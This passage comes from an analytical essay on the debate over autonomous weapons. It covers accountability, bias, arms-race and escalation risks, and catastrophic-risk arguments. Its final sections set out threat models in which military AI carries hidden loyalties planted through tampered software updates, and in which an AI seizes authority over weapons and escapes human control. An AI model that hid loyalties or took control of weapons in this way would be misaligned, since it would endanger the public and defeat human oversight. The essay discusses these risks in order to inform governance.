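5. So nobody can fairly answer for the death, and using the weapon is unacceptable.

Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

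Human Rights Watch considers whether commanders or manufacturers could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch argues that an officer cannot know what an opaque system will do, and cannot punish it afterwards. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but American law largely shields defence contractors. They are immune from claims over a design defect, for example, if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Few victims would have the money or the evidence to sue anyway. Shifting liability to manufacturers might even lead officers to use the weapons more freely, because they would expect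 someone else to take the blame.

A military lawyer might reply that existing law already covers unpredictable weapons, and that Human Rights Watch relies on the wrong part of it. Command responsibility applies to crimes committed by subordinates, but a drone is a weapon, and people who fire weapons are responsible for firing them. The ICRC's legal analysis supports this reply. It treats activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what might trigger it as an indiscriminate attack, "tantamount to blind firing". So a commander is responsible for the civilian deaths if he could foresee them, and for using the weapon at all if he had no idea what it would do.

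The remaining gap is narrower than Sparrow's argument requires. Suppose a weapon passes its legal review, the commander takes every reasonable precaution, and the weapon then destroys a wedding party for a reason nobody could have foreseen. A court could not fairly convict anyone. But the same is true when a fin breaks on a guided missile, and states have not banned guided missiles. If autonomous weapons failed like this far more often, the failures would soon be foreseeable, and the next commander could no longer plead ignorance.

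The better reply is that fault would be hard to prove. An officer can always say that he trusted the test results, and a prosecutor who cannot reconstruct why the system fired will struggle to show that he shouldn't have. Heyns suggested that states could name the responsible person before each use, record every lethal strike and review the footage whoever the victim was, divide responsibility among those involved, or rely more on the responsibility of the state itself. He also thought that a robot's digital trail might make its actions easier to scrutinise than a soldier's. None of this would satisfy a family that wants to see someone in court. Still, if such measures can close most of the accountability gap, the argument supports strict conditions on the use of autonomous weapons more than a ban.

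### Sensor data, bias and the spread to policing

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots use the term "digital dehumanization" for selecting human targets by measurements such as weight, heat or sound. Two arguments follow, one about bias and one about where the weapons will end up.

The bias argument is that software that recognises people makes more mistakes about some groups than others, so a weapon that relied on it would wrongly kill more people from the groups it misidentifies most. The evidence comes mainly from civilian software. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rate was at most 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was above 20% in one program and above 34% in the other two.

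A researcher tested a model that an autonomous weapon could use, and found that it would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. With more data, the model made the same mistake with higher confidence. Bias can also work against men. A system trained on military records, in which most fighters are male, may too often classify male civilians as fighters.

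This evidence is by analogy, since most autonomous weapons in use today detect missiles and radars, not faces. One objection is that bias is easier to measure and correct in software than in soldiers. Human Rights Watch replies that soldiers can learn to recognise their prejudices and can be held accountable for them, and that collecting better data on marginalised people would mean watching them more closely. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* likewise warns that the weapons' need for personal data could make mass surveillance normal in both war and peace. Developers could avoid some of this surveillance by paying volunteers for data, but they would probably struggle to find volunteers among the enemy's population.

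The argument about spread is that governments will also use these weapons outside war, where far stricter rules apply. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy fighter, but police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and they are supposed to try persuasion first. So a weapon that complied fully with the law of war could still be unlawful for police to use. Human Rights Watch adds that people facing an armed machine may not know how to behave, and that the machine could mistake their fear for a threat. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at demonstrations.

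Predictions of this kind are hard to test, and a government could allow a weapon in war but forbid it at home. Heyns relied on precedent, noting that armed forces first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then armed them once doing so offered an advantage. Borders are a likely place for the change to begin. In 2013 he listed South Korean guard robots in the demilitarised zone, which people operated but which had an "automatic mode". Police and security forces in several places, including France and Hong Kong, now use drones to film protesters, though this is far short of using drones to shoot them.

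Self-restraint can also be temporary. Heyns praised a 2012 Pentagon directive that required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force". A January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped that requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

The possibility that police might use autonomous weapons also affects where states should negotiate. The CCW talks concentrate on armed conflict, so Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers peacetime policing as well.

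### If the machine never made a mistake

The dignity argument would apply even to an autonomous weapon that struck only people its user could lawfully kill, and Human Rights Watch says it would still want prohibitions in that case.

The accountability argument would no longer apply, because there would be no unlawful deaths for anyone to answer for. Heyns also worried about a "vacuum of moral responsibility", in which people die lawfully and nobody feels morally responsible for killing them. That worry would remain, but it is a form of the dignity argument. The argument about bias would mostly disappear too, because without errors there could be no unequal error rates. Bias could still affect where governments send the weapons. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law whom Human Rights Watch cites, expects governments to use them most in places where those governments already violate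 the rights of people of colour and Muslim civilians.

If machines were perfectly accurate, the legal-judgement argument would be weaker for surrender than for proportionality. There is usually a fact about whether a soldier has given up, so a perfect machine would solve the problem of surrender, though the ICRC would still object that no person had made the legal determination. It isn't clear what perfect accuracy would mean for proportionality, because two reasonable commanders can disagree about how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify. Without an agreed answer, the machine's judgement can't be tested, and somebody has to take responsibility for the choice.

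Better targeting technology strengthens the concern about repression. A weapon that followed the law perfectly would not fire on a peaceful crowd, but it is much harder to build than one that perfectly hits whomever its owner selects, including peaceful protesters. This second kind of weapon would suit a dictator better than soldiers do, since soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Its existence might be enough to keep people from protesting.

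### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC's position of 12 May 2021 would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit all others.

The ban on unpredictable weapons follows almost directly from existing law, which forbids weapons that users can't direct at a specific military target or whose effects they can't limit. Users can't do either if they can't predict how the weapon will behave. The ICRC has in mind weapons that keep learning after launch, and swarms whose members interact in ways nobody designed. If engineers found ways to make a weapon's behaviour predictable, it could leave this category, because the reason for the ban would no longer apply.

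The ban on weapons that target people is based on an ethical objection to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software, and on the legal argument that a fixed profile can't account for changes in a person's status. The ICRC adds that swarms unable to recognise surrender or injury could keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight until none were left. That could violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

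Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel where troops are staying for the night or a bridge that the enemy is about to cross could not be attacked, because its status depends on circumstances. A target profile for utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed would also fit trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Further limits would apply to the area, duration and number of strikes, and a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

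These rules would stop a machine from attacking a soldier on foot but allow it to destroy a tank with four soldiers inside. The legal argument explains the difference fairly well, since a tank remains a military object and a crew that wants to surrender can climb out. Dignity explains it less well, because the crew die when a signature matches a profile, without anyone having considered them as individuals. If dignity were the main basis for the position, the ban should probably extend to crewed vehicles. The ICRC's distinction therefore seems to rest more on its legal argument than on its ethical one.

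The argument may also have exceptions, since the ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. The best candidate is a fenced and clearly marked strip along a front line, where a sentry gun would be most unlikely to meet a civilian, though it might well meet an enemy soldier crossing to surrender.

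The ICRC believes careful legal reviews should already lead states to many of these limits. It still wants a treaty, because states disagree about what existing law requires and because it doesn't think existing law answers every ethical question. It would also like states to act before weapons that target people are widely used, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

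## The arms-control and security case

An autonomous weapon could obey the law of war in every strike and still help to start a war. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined this risk in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He assumed that militaries could use such weapons lawfully in at least some places, such as under the sea, and asked what might still go wrong. For example, a drone might destroy a legitimate military target during a crisis when its own government did not want to shoot at anyone.

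Security scholars want to protect "strategic stability". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the term for a confrontation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, so war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, distinguish two ways to lose stability: an arms race, in which each side's new weapons prompt the other to build more, and an unstable crisis, in which waiting looks more dangerous than attacking.

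These concerns fit awkwardly into the Geneva talks, which are mainly about humanitarian law. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026* that many states welcomed the 2025 consultations in New York partly because they could discuss security problems there, such as the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups.

### Machines reacting to machines

Scharre's central concept is "damage potential", the harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person can stop it. He compares weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could hunt for up to a day.

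If the sensor mistakes civilian radars for military ones, the HARM probably won't hit one, because a civilian radar would have to lie in its narrow field of view. The Harpy has much longer to find a wrong target but can hit only one. The drone could keep firing until it runs out of missiles, and every other drone of that type would have the same fault. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at once.

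Scharre's main real-world example is the American Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One battery shot down an allied Tornado jet after the software classified it as an anti-radar missile and the crew approved the shot. Days later, another battery responded to a ballistic missile that did not exist and destroyed a US Navy F-18. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, but 60 batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the chance of an error in any one encounter was tiny. Human involvement did not prevent either accident, but it let the army halt the systems and keep the errors from multiplying. Scharre thinks full autonomy would remove that benefit.

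The outcome is harder to predict when two opponents' programs interact. Altmann and Sauer point to civilian examples. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. A year earlier, automated trading contributed to a "flash crash" in which the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Exchanges now suspend trading when prices fall too quickly, but Scharre observes that nobody has the authority to call "time out" in a war. SIPRI's *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions* raises a similar concern that AI agents in general may be hard to predict when many of them interact.

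The stock-market analogy is limited because a trade takes a fraction of a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and eventually runs out of ammunition. People would often have more time to intervene than traders did. Altmann and Sauer also accept that these spirals would not arise against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

### An illustration: two patrols over a strait

The following is an illustration, not a real event. Two states, North and South, dispute a strait. In a tense week each sends 20 armed drones to patrol its own side, and neither government wants a fight. Both fleets may return fire at any drone that is tracking them with a targeting radar. Each also has two rules of its own:

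- North: if a targeting radar locks on to one of our drones, send the nearest three to support it. Do not fire unless the other side fires.
- South: if an armed drone crosses the middle line, lock a targeting radar on to it but hold fire. If several armed drones come within five kilometres of one of ours, treat this as an attack and fire.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | A navigation fault takes a northern drone across the line, nine kilometres from a southern one. |
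| 1 second | The southern drone locks its radar on to the intruder. |
| 3 seconds | Three northern drones turn to support it, and an alert appears on the northern duty officer's screen. |
| 25 seconds | The northern group comes within five kilometres, and the southern drone fires. |
| 26 seconds | The northern drones return fire at every southern drone tracking them. Those drones fire back. |
| 60 seconds | Eleven drones are down. The duty officer is on the phone to her superior. |

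A sensible officer might have approved either state's rules. The exchange resulted from how the two sets of rules interacted, which neither state could test because each knew only its own. Altmann and Sauer make the same point about swarms in general, and add that even a glint of sunlight could look like a rocket flame and trigger a response.

North could have prevented the exchange with a rule to turn back whenever a radar locks on. But if South learned of that rule, it could clear the strait of northern drones just by switching on its radars. Scharre calls this exploitation "behavioral hacking". The risk of it gives both states a reason to hide the rules they would need to compare.

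### The fear of falling behind

International-relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, so they respond in kind and all of them may end up worse off. Decisions about how long to test a weapon can create such a dilemma. Suppose a state wants two more years of testing but can't see how much its rival is doing. If it waits and the rival's weapon works, it might lose a war. If it fields its own weapon early, it risks accidents. Losing a war seems worse, so it cuts testing short, and the rival reasons the same way.

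American officials have described this pressure openly. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who predicted in 2016 that other countries would be less constrained and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it didn't follow. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but might have to reconsider if a competitor was willing to. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed, saying in 2017 that he wanted to keep people involved in the decision.

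The pressure has probably grown since. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the US vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons, and a Pentagon memo of January 2026 set out a plan to accelerate military AI. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that competition may lead states to field AI before testing it enough, and that secrecy encourages each to assume the worst about the others. This is good evidence that governments feel pressure to hurry, but it doesn't show that any of them has skipped tests as a result.

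Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran a Pentagon office on emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, doubts that they would do so lightly. He argues that armed forces want weapons that work, and that the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. He also thinks the danger depends on the pace of progress. If the technology improves quickly, engineers may fix its faults sooner, and if it improves slowly, generals will probably wait. The danger is greatest at a pace in between, when a system is impressive enough to buy but still unreliable.

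This is a good answer for faults that a test range can reveal, but it doesn't help much with the strait, where both fleets could have passed every test their owners set.

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread quickly if a leading power deploys them. Autonomy is mostly software, which others can copy or steal, and many of the sensors are cheap commercial products, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a huge state programme. A government or armed group that cares little about reliability or civilians could settle for a crude version. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer considered such weapons not yet operational. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, now calls them "a battlefield reality" in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

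### Fewer soldiers at risk

Altmann and Sauer share Heyns's worry that leaders who risk none of their own soldiers will use force more readily, and think it applies especially to democracies. The worry extends beyond opponents of the weapons. A 2017 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, supports the American position in Geneva but accepts that the United States and like-minded states might become "more willing to enter conflict or use lethal force".

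Remote-controlled drones already keep pilots out of danger, so the objection has to rest on what autonomy adds. Altmann and Sauer argue that it mainly allows drones to be used in larger numbers. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones that coordinated their own formation. Swarms like this could be cheap, and they could attack from many directions at once, which would make them hard to stop and give an advantage to whoever struck first. Each drone might carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to damage an antenna or kill a political leader. Altmann and Sauer concede that a low price alone doesn't make a weapon more likely to be used. Their argument depends on the combination of low cost, few casualties and weak defences, so it becomes much weaker if defences against swarms improve.

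Removing people can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the deaths it would cause were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. So uncrewed weapons may make it easier both to start a confrontation and to ignore a provocation. Altmann and Sauer cite war games as support for the first effect, but theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

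### Accidents that look like orders

In a crisis, governments try to infer one another's intentions from military movements. A warship that turns away suggests caution, because observers can usually assume that a captain gave the order and answers to superiors. An autonomous drone that turns towards a border is harder to interpret. A leader may have ordered the move, the drone may be following a rule that a programmer wrote months earlier, its software may have failed, or someone may have hacked it.

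After the exchange over the strait, southern officials would know that northern drones had crossed the line and converged on a southern one, while northern officials would know that South had been the first to lock on and to fire. Both accounts would be accurate, and each would make the other side look like the aggressor.

North could explain that a navigation fault had started it all, but South would have little reason to believe this, since a state that had ordered a probing attack would say the same. Horowitz notes that accidents are hard to prove when software is involved. An outside observer can't see how much autonomy the drone had. Conventional accidents raise the same problem, but a government can at least show that it did not approve by putting a reckless pilot on public trial, even though this does it some harm. It has no similarly convincing way to punish software.

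Scholars have written less about this danger than about speed, and Horowitz considers it an open question how states would signal with AI. There is also little history to consult. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Pakistan's defence minister told the UN Security Council that the fighting with India in May 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another. He took it as proof of the danger. But he represented one of the two sides, and the fighting ended in a ceasefire within days, so the episode is weak evidence that autonomous weapons make a conflict escalate out of control.

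### Could autonomy make crises safer?

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which Horowitz singled out two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed may let a country lose sooner as well as win sooner. A leader who fears sudden defeat has a reason to strike early.

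Speed can also help. If software recognises an attack sooner, leaders have more time to think and may be less likely to act in panic on a false alarm. Tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal errors that a machine might avoid. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that, since a drone has no life to protect, its owner can program it to hold fire for longer than a frightened soldier would. In the strait, programming the drones not to return fire, even to avoid being shot down, would have limited the loss to one or two machines.

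Autonomy might also strengthen deterrence. An army whose drones keep fighting after an enemy has jammed their radio links is harder to defeat in a surprise attack, so an enemy has less reason to launch one. Horowitz makes a related argument about uncrewed nuclear platforms that could survive a first strike, though he also sees a risk of accidents. But these jam-resistant drones could also carry out a surprise attack, and a neighbour can't easily tell whether they are meant for defence or attack.

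Horowitz expects the balance to change over time. Early users tend to trust a new technology too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little and disregard a machine that is right, for example one that would have exposed a false warning. Trust comes to match performance only with experience. He acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to decide between the optimists and the pessimists, at least on nuclear systems, his main subject. Much of the literature on conventional weapons also relies on hypothetical cases. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, for instance, constructs five scenarios to explore how autonomous weapons might change a confrontation.

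This uncertainty leads to different remedies. Horowitz favours confidence-building measures, modest steps such as notifications and shared rules of conduct that help rivals avoid a war neither wants. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set up procedures for American and Soviet warships operating near each other. He says it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Under an "autonomous incidents agreement", one state might tell another that its armed drones were on patrol and report a navigation fault as soon as it noticed one. He thinks this would work best in peacetime. States would worry about revealing what their weapons can do or helping a rival make its own more reliable.

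Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons. They reject a voluntary code based on humanitarian law because it would do nothing about escalation. They also consider an agreement among the leading military powers to keep swarms apart and not target nuclear weapons, but doubt that any state with the weapons would accept such a large loss of capability. That objection also counts against their own proposal, because a complete ban would take even more capability from those states. Their best answer is that a ban would also address the legal and ethical objections and so might attract wider support. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer still held that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweighed its military benefits.

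### Checking what the software does

Arms-control inspectors traditionally count objects such as missiles, warheads or tanks. Counting does not work for autonomy, because a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't can be physically identical. Altmann and Sauer suggest that the difference might be a single checkbox on the operator's screen. Few governments would let foreigners read the code that runs their weapons. Even if one did, it could change the software back minutes after the inspectors left.

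One proposal is to check compliance after a strike. Each weapon would carry a tamper-resistant recorder, called a "glass box", that logged the sensor data and every command from its operator. If one state suspected another of an illegal autonomous strike, it could ask for the encrypted record, and an international body would examine whether a person had selected and approved the target.

The recorder could work reasonably well for a treaty meant to protect people from machines that choose whom to kill, because an investigation after an unlawful strike can establish who was responsible and perhaps deter the next one. It is much less useful against an arms race. A state worried about a surprise attack needs to know beforehand whether its rival's drones can fight without people, and the recorder would provide that evidence only after the attack. Every party could obey the treaty for years and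 still be ready to let its weapons fight without people on the first day of a war, so each would have a reason to prepare for the others doing this.

Some of the danger is visible from outside, however. Damage potential, in Scharre's sense, depends partly on a weapon's warhead size, missile load and range, and rivals can estimate these without seeing any code. They can also often see where armed drones are patrolling. An agreement to keep armed drones 50 kilometres apart in the strait would make a navigation fault much less likely to start a battle, even though it would not reveal whether either fleet was autonomous.

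## The catastrophic-risk case

The imagined battle over the strait would interest a catastrophic-risk researcher mainly for what it might lead to, since losing eleven drones kills nobody. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least a million people across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years, a threshold few wars have met.

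Small chances of enormous harm can outweigh likely benefits. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* for readers who care most about catastrophic risks and who, he believed, were too sceptical about autonomous weapons. One of his arguments compares a war between human armies, which would kill N soldiers, with a war between machines, which would kill none but would raise the probability of a nuclear exchange that killed M people by a small amount, p. The machine war would kill more people on average whenever p × M is greater than N. If N is 50,000 and M is a billion, an increase of one in 20,000 is enough to cancel the benefit.

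If machines instead made nuclear war less likely by one in 20,000, they would save 50,000 lives on average, in addition to the soldiers' lives. The conclusion therefore depends on whether p is positive, which the calculation doesn't establish. A commenter on the essay thought p might well be negative, because an incident that kills nobody is less likely to escalate.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect the opposite, because they share Heyns's worry that leaders who risk none of their own soldiers will go to war more readily. They add that this effect would grow as the machines improved, even if the weapons killed no more civilians than human soldiers do. A weaker enemy that could no longer inflict casualties on the battlefield might turn to terrorism or assassination. This is plausible,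 but like the security scholars' arguments about machine-speed escalation, it has little direct evidence.

Catastrophic-risk researchers also make three arguments that are more distinctive: that autonomous weapons make mass killing cheap, that they replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and that military competition leads states to give up control of AI.

### Killing that scales with money

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concludes in *Robots in war* (2016) that the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons will come from their numbers, more than from any superiority in combat. A few people would be enough to acquire and program a million of them, whereas a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something like a whole state to support them. Remotely piloted drones don't let a few people use so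 many weapons, because each drone needs an operator.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the people required grow with the size of a force.

| Force | Assumed staffing | People for 1,000 units | People for 100,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gunmen | One support worker each | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Reusable autonomous drones | 10 planners, plus one technician per 20 drones | 60 | 5,010 |
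| Single-use autonomous drones | 10 planners, plus one handler per 500 drones | 12 | 210 |

At $500 each, also a hypothetical figure, 100,000 drones would cost $50 million, less than a modern fighter jet. Russell expects such a force to need "no support personnel". If he is wrong and the drones need regular servicing, 100,000 of them would require about 5,000 people. An organisation of that size would be hard to hide and would have to grow with the fleet. But it would still be a fortieth of the size of the equivalent army, and its members would not have to see the people the drones kill.

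The catastrophic-risk case mainly concerns small drones that hunt people. Aguirre worries much less about autonomous weapons that attack crewed vehicles and bases, because the damage falls mostly on armed forces. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Russell adds that a swarm could kill selectively, for example every member of a religious group in a city, while leaving the buildings intact. An attacker could also go from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line. Using a nuclear weapon does cross such a line, which probably helps explain why nobody has used one in war since 1945.

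In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin estimated in about 2018 that killing everyone with drones would cost at least $300 billion, assuming a population of ten billion, one $30 drone per person and no failures. He thought no superpower would spend more than about $100 billion on such a weapon. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths. On Turchin's assumptions, the drones needed to kill that many people would cost $30 million, so their price would not be the obstacle.

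Delivery is a bigger obstacle. The cheap drones Turchin had in mind fly for about ten minutes and cover a kilometre or two, so large carriers have to bring them close to their victims, and he expected these to cost more than the drones. Maas and colleagues concluded that production limits and costs left swarms uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction, and that swarms were not yet likely to cause a global catastrophe. Production has since become less of a limit. Russia and Ukraine each say they make more than a million drones a year, though most of those that attack people still need a pilot.

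The best objection is that people would defend themselves. The commenter on Aguirre's essay pointed out that at any moment most people are indoors or in vehicles, word of an attack would spread within minutes, and small drones soon run out of power. Defensive drones would improve along with the attackers. Building hundreds of thousands of lethal drones would also be a major industrial project, beyond the reach of any terrorist group.

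Aguirre replied that this scenario assumed attackers with limited ambitions and defenders willing to pay to protect every vulnerable place. He agreed that small states were a far greater danger than terrorists, but noted that manufacturers export drones and that weapons sold to states sometimes end up with armed groups.

The objection is convincing for a surprise terrorist attack on a rich country. It is much weaker when a government attacks a minority within its own borders, because the government has no delivery problem and faces no air defences. That may be the most plausible way for these weapons to kill on a huge scale, though such a massacre would fall outside Maas and colleagues' definition if it stayed in one region. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed more than half a million people without advanced technology, many of them with machetes, but the organisers needed well over a hundred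 thousand participants, a requirement that autonomous weapons would remove.

Someone who fears only mass killing could accept a treaty that sets a minimum size for autonomous weapons. Russell describes a 2019 meeting at Max Tegmark's house where supporters and opponents of the weapons discussed a minimum weight and explosive payload. Such a limit would rule out small anti-personnel drones but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought such a deal would be better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, which is the main objection of those who oppose the weapons on grounds of dignity.

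### An army that cannot refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Commanders of the special forces units assigned to the assault refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Leaders who want to seize power or have protesters shot usually need many people to cooperate, and some may refuse.

Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people a regime needs to control a population. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI could let an ever smaller group rule without enlisting millions of willing officials. AI could also make such a regime last longer, since dictatorships often become vulnerable when the dictator dies and an AI system would not die with him. They consider this a catastrophe even if few people are killed, because a tyranny that nobody could ever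 overthrow would damage humanity's prospects for as long as it lasted.

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) is an interview about a paper Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The most direct route they describe is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. A hidden loyalty would be especially dangerous in an armed force that bought most of its software from one supplier, because a single tampered update could spread it through much of the force.

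Any of this could lead to lasting tyranny only if three conditions were met, and today's armed forces meet none of them. Machines would have to make up enough of the armed forces to defeat the human soldiers who resisted. To hold the country afterwards, they would also have to guard buildings, search homes and arrest people, which is much harder to automate than flying a drone into a vehicle. Finally, very few people would have to control the machines.

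The possibility that soldiers will refuse orders can deter a massacre even if refusals are rare, because a ruler who can't be sure that the army will obey has a reason not to give the order. A refusal may not stop an order that has already been given. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the army replaced him and went in. But known cases like this one don't show how often the possibility of refusal has deterred leaders, because nobody records the massacres they decided against.

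A more serious objection is that machines still depend on people for fuel, spare parts, ammunition and software fixes, and those people can also go on strike or sabotage the fleet. Automation would then move the power to refuse from soldiers to technicians rather than abolish it. The reply is that technicians are fewer, so a ruler can choose them for loyalty and pay them well. They also have less occasion to refuse because, unlike a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, a mechanic who changes a battery may not know what the machine will be used for.

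A coup can be over in days, before a strike by mechanics has much effect, but repression has to continue for years. The need for human mechanics is therefore a poor safeguard against a coup but a fairly good one against permanent tyranny, at least until machines can also do the repairs.

Developers could instead build the refusal into the machine. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and they want developers to check those systems for secret loyalties. A weapon programmed never to fire on its own country's citizens might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But someone has to be able to update the software, and whoever controls the updates could remove the restriction.

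Aguirre points out that a weapon that can disobey its commander may become impossible to control, while one that can't disobey removes a barrier to atrocities. People who worry about coups want machines that sometimes refuse orders, which usually alarms people who worry about losing control of AI. A narrow, fixed list of forbidden actions might satisfy both groups, but an order to arrest "terrorists" may be lawful or the start of a coup, depending on facts the machine can't detect.

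Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that states should not field combat units made up entirely of machines, and that autonomous weapons should fight only where their own side also has a meaningful human presence. Soldiers who are present can see and report what happens, and the researchers would also give journalists and independent observers access. This addresses both refusal and secrecy, but it gives up the advantage armed forces most want from the technology, which is keeping their soldiers out of danger.

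### Racing to hand over control

Hendrycks and colleagues use a hypothetical choice to show why a state might give power to a system it might not be able to control. Military leaders believe that making their weapons more autonomous carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, possibly leading to human extinction, and that holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. If autonomy would remove the risk of defeat, they will go ahead unless they think extinction is at least 9.9 times as bad as losing (0.99 divided by 0.10). A leader who expects to be killed and to see the country destroyed may not think extinction is that much worse than defeat, even though it obviously is to an outsider.

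If the rival reasons the same way, the security dilemma recurs with much higher stakes. If each side has an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19%, and neither has gained an advantage.

These percentages are made up, and no real leader will face such a simple choice. But governments have accepted very large risks before. Hendrycks and colleagues cite President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even.

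A handover would probably be gradual. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI advisers keep making better decisions than officers, so commanders rely on them more. Then a new weapon shortens the time available to respond, and officials reluctantly let machines retaliate. They would prefer every country to automate less, but don't trust their rivals to do so. Garcia likewise warns that authority may pass to machines without anyone fully intending or understanding it.

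This also partly answers Horowitz's point that armed forces don't want unreliable weapons. The commanders in the story give up authority because the systems have an excellent record, but that record may not extend to a crisis unlike any before it. Competition can also make control harder more directly. Russell argues that a weapon fighting other autonomous weapons has to keep changing its behaviour, because a predictable one will lose. If the enemy can't predict what a weapon will do, its owner will probably find it difficult too.

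Even so, losing control of a weapon is usually a local disaster. A runaway drone crashes when its battery runs out. An AI system could threaten humanity only if it had authority over many weapons, or could seize it, and people could not shut the system down. Whether that is realistic depends on how AI develops, and expectations differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute funded, distinguishes several views. People who see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology worry about brittle systems and operators who trust them too much. Those who expect AI to become an autonomous power worry about losing control of systems far more powerful than humans. People in both groups can sign the same statement about military AI and still disagree about whether it could end civilisation.

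Turchin makes a related argument that a standing robot army would make it easier for an AI to kill everyone, since the means would already exist. One objection is that an AI clever enough to seize an army could find some other way. That is probably true of a vastly superhuman system, and banning the weapons would achieve little against one. Not having a large robot army would still help against a less capable hostile system.

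The arms race could also affect the development of advanced AI in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, rates AI-driven war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and notes that war has more precedent than an AI takeover. It also says that competition over artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, makes international rivalry seem more all-or-nothing. Leaders who see the rivalry this way are the most likely to believe they face a 99% chance of defeat.

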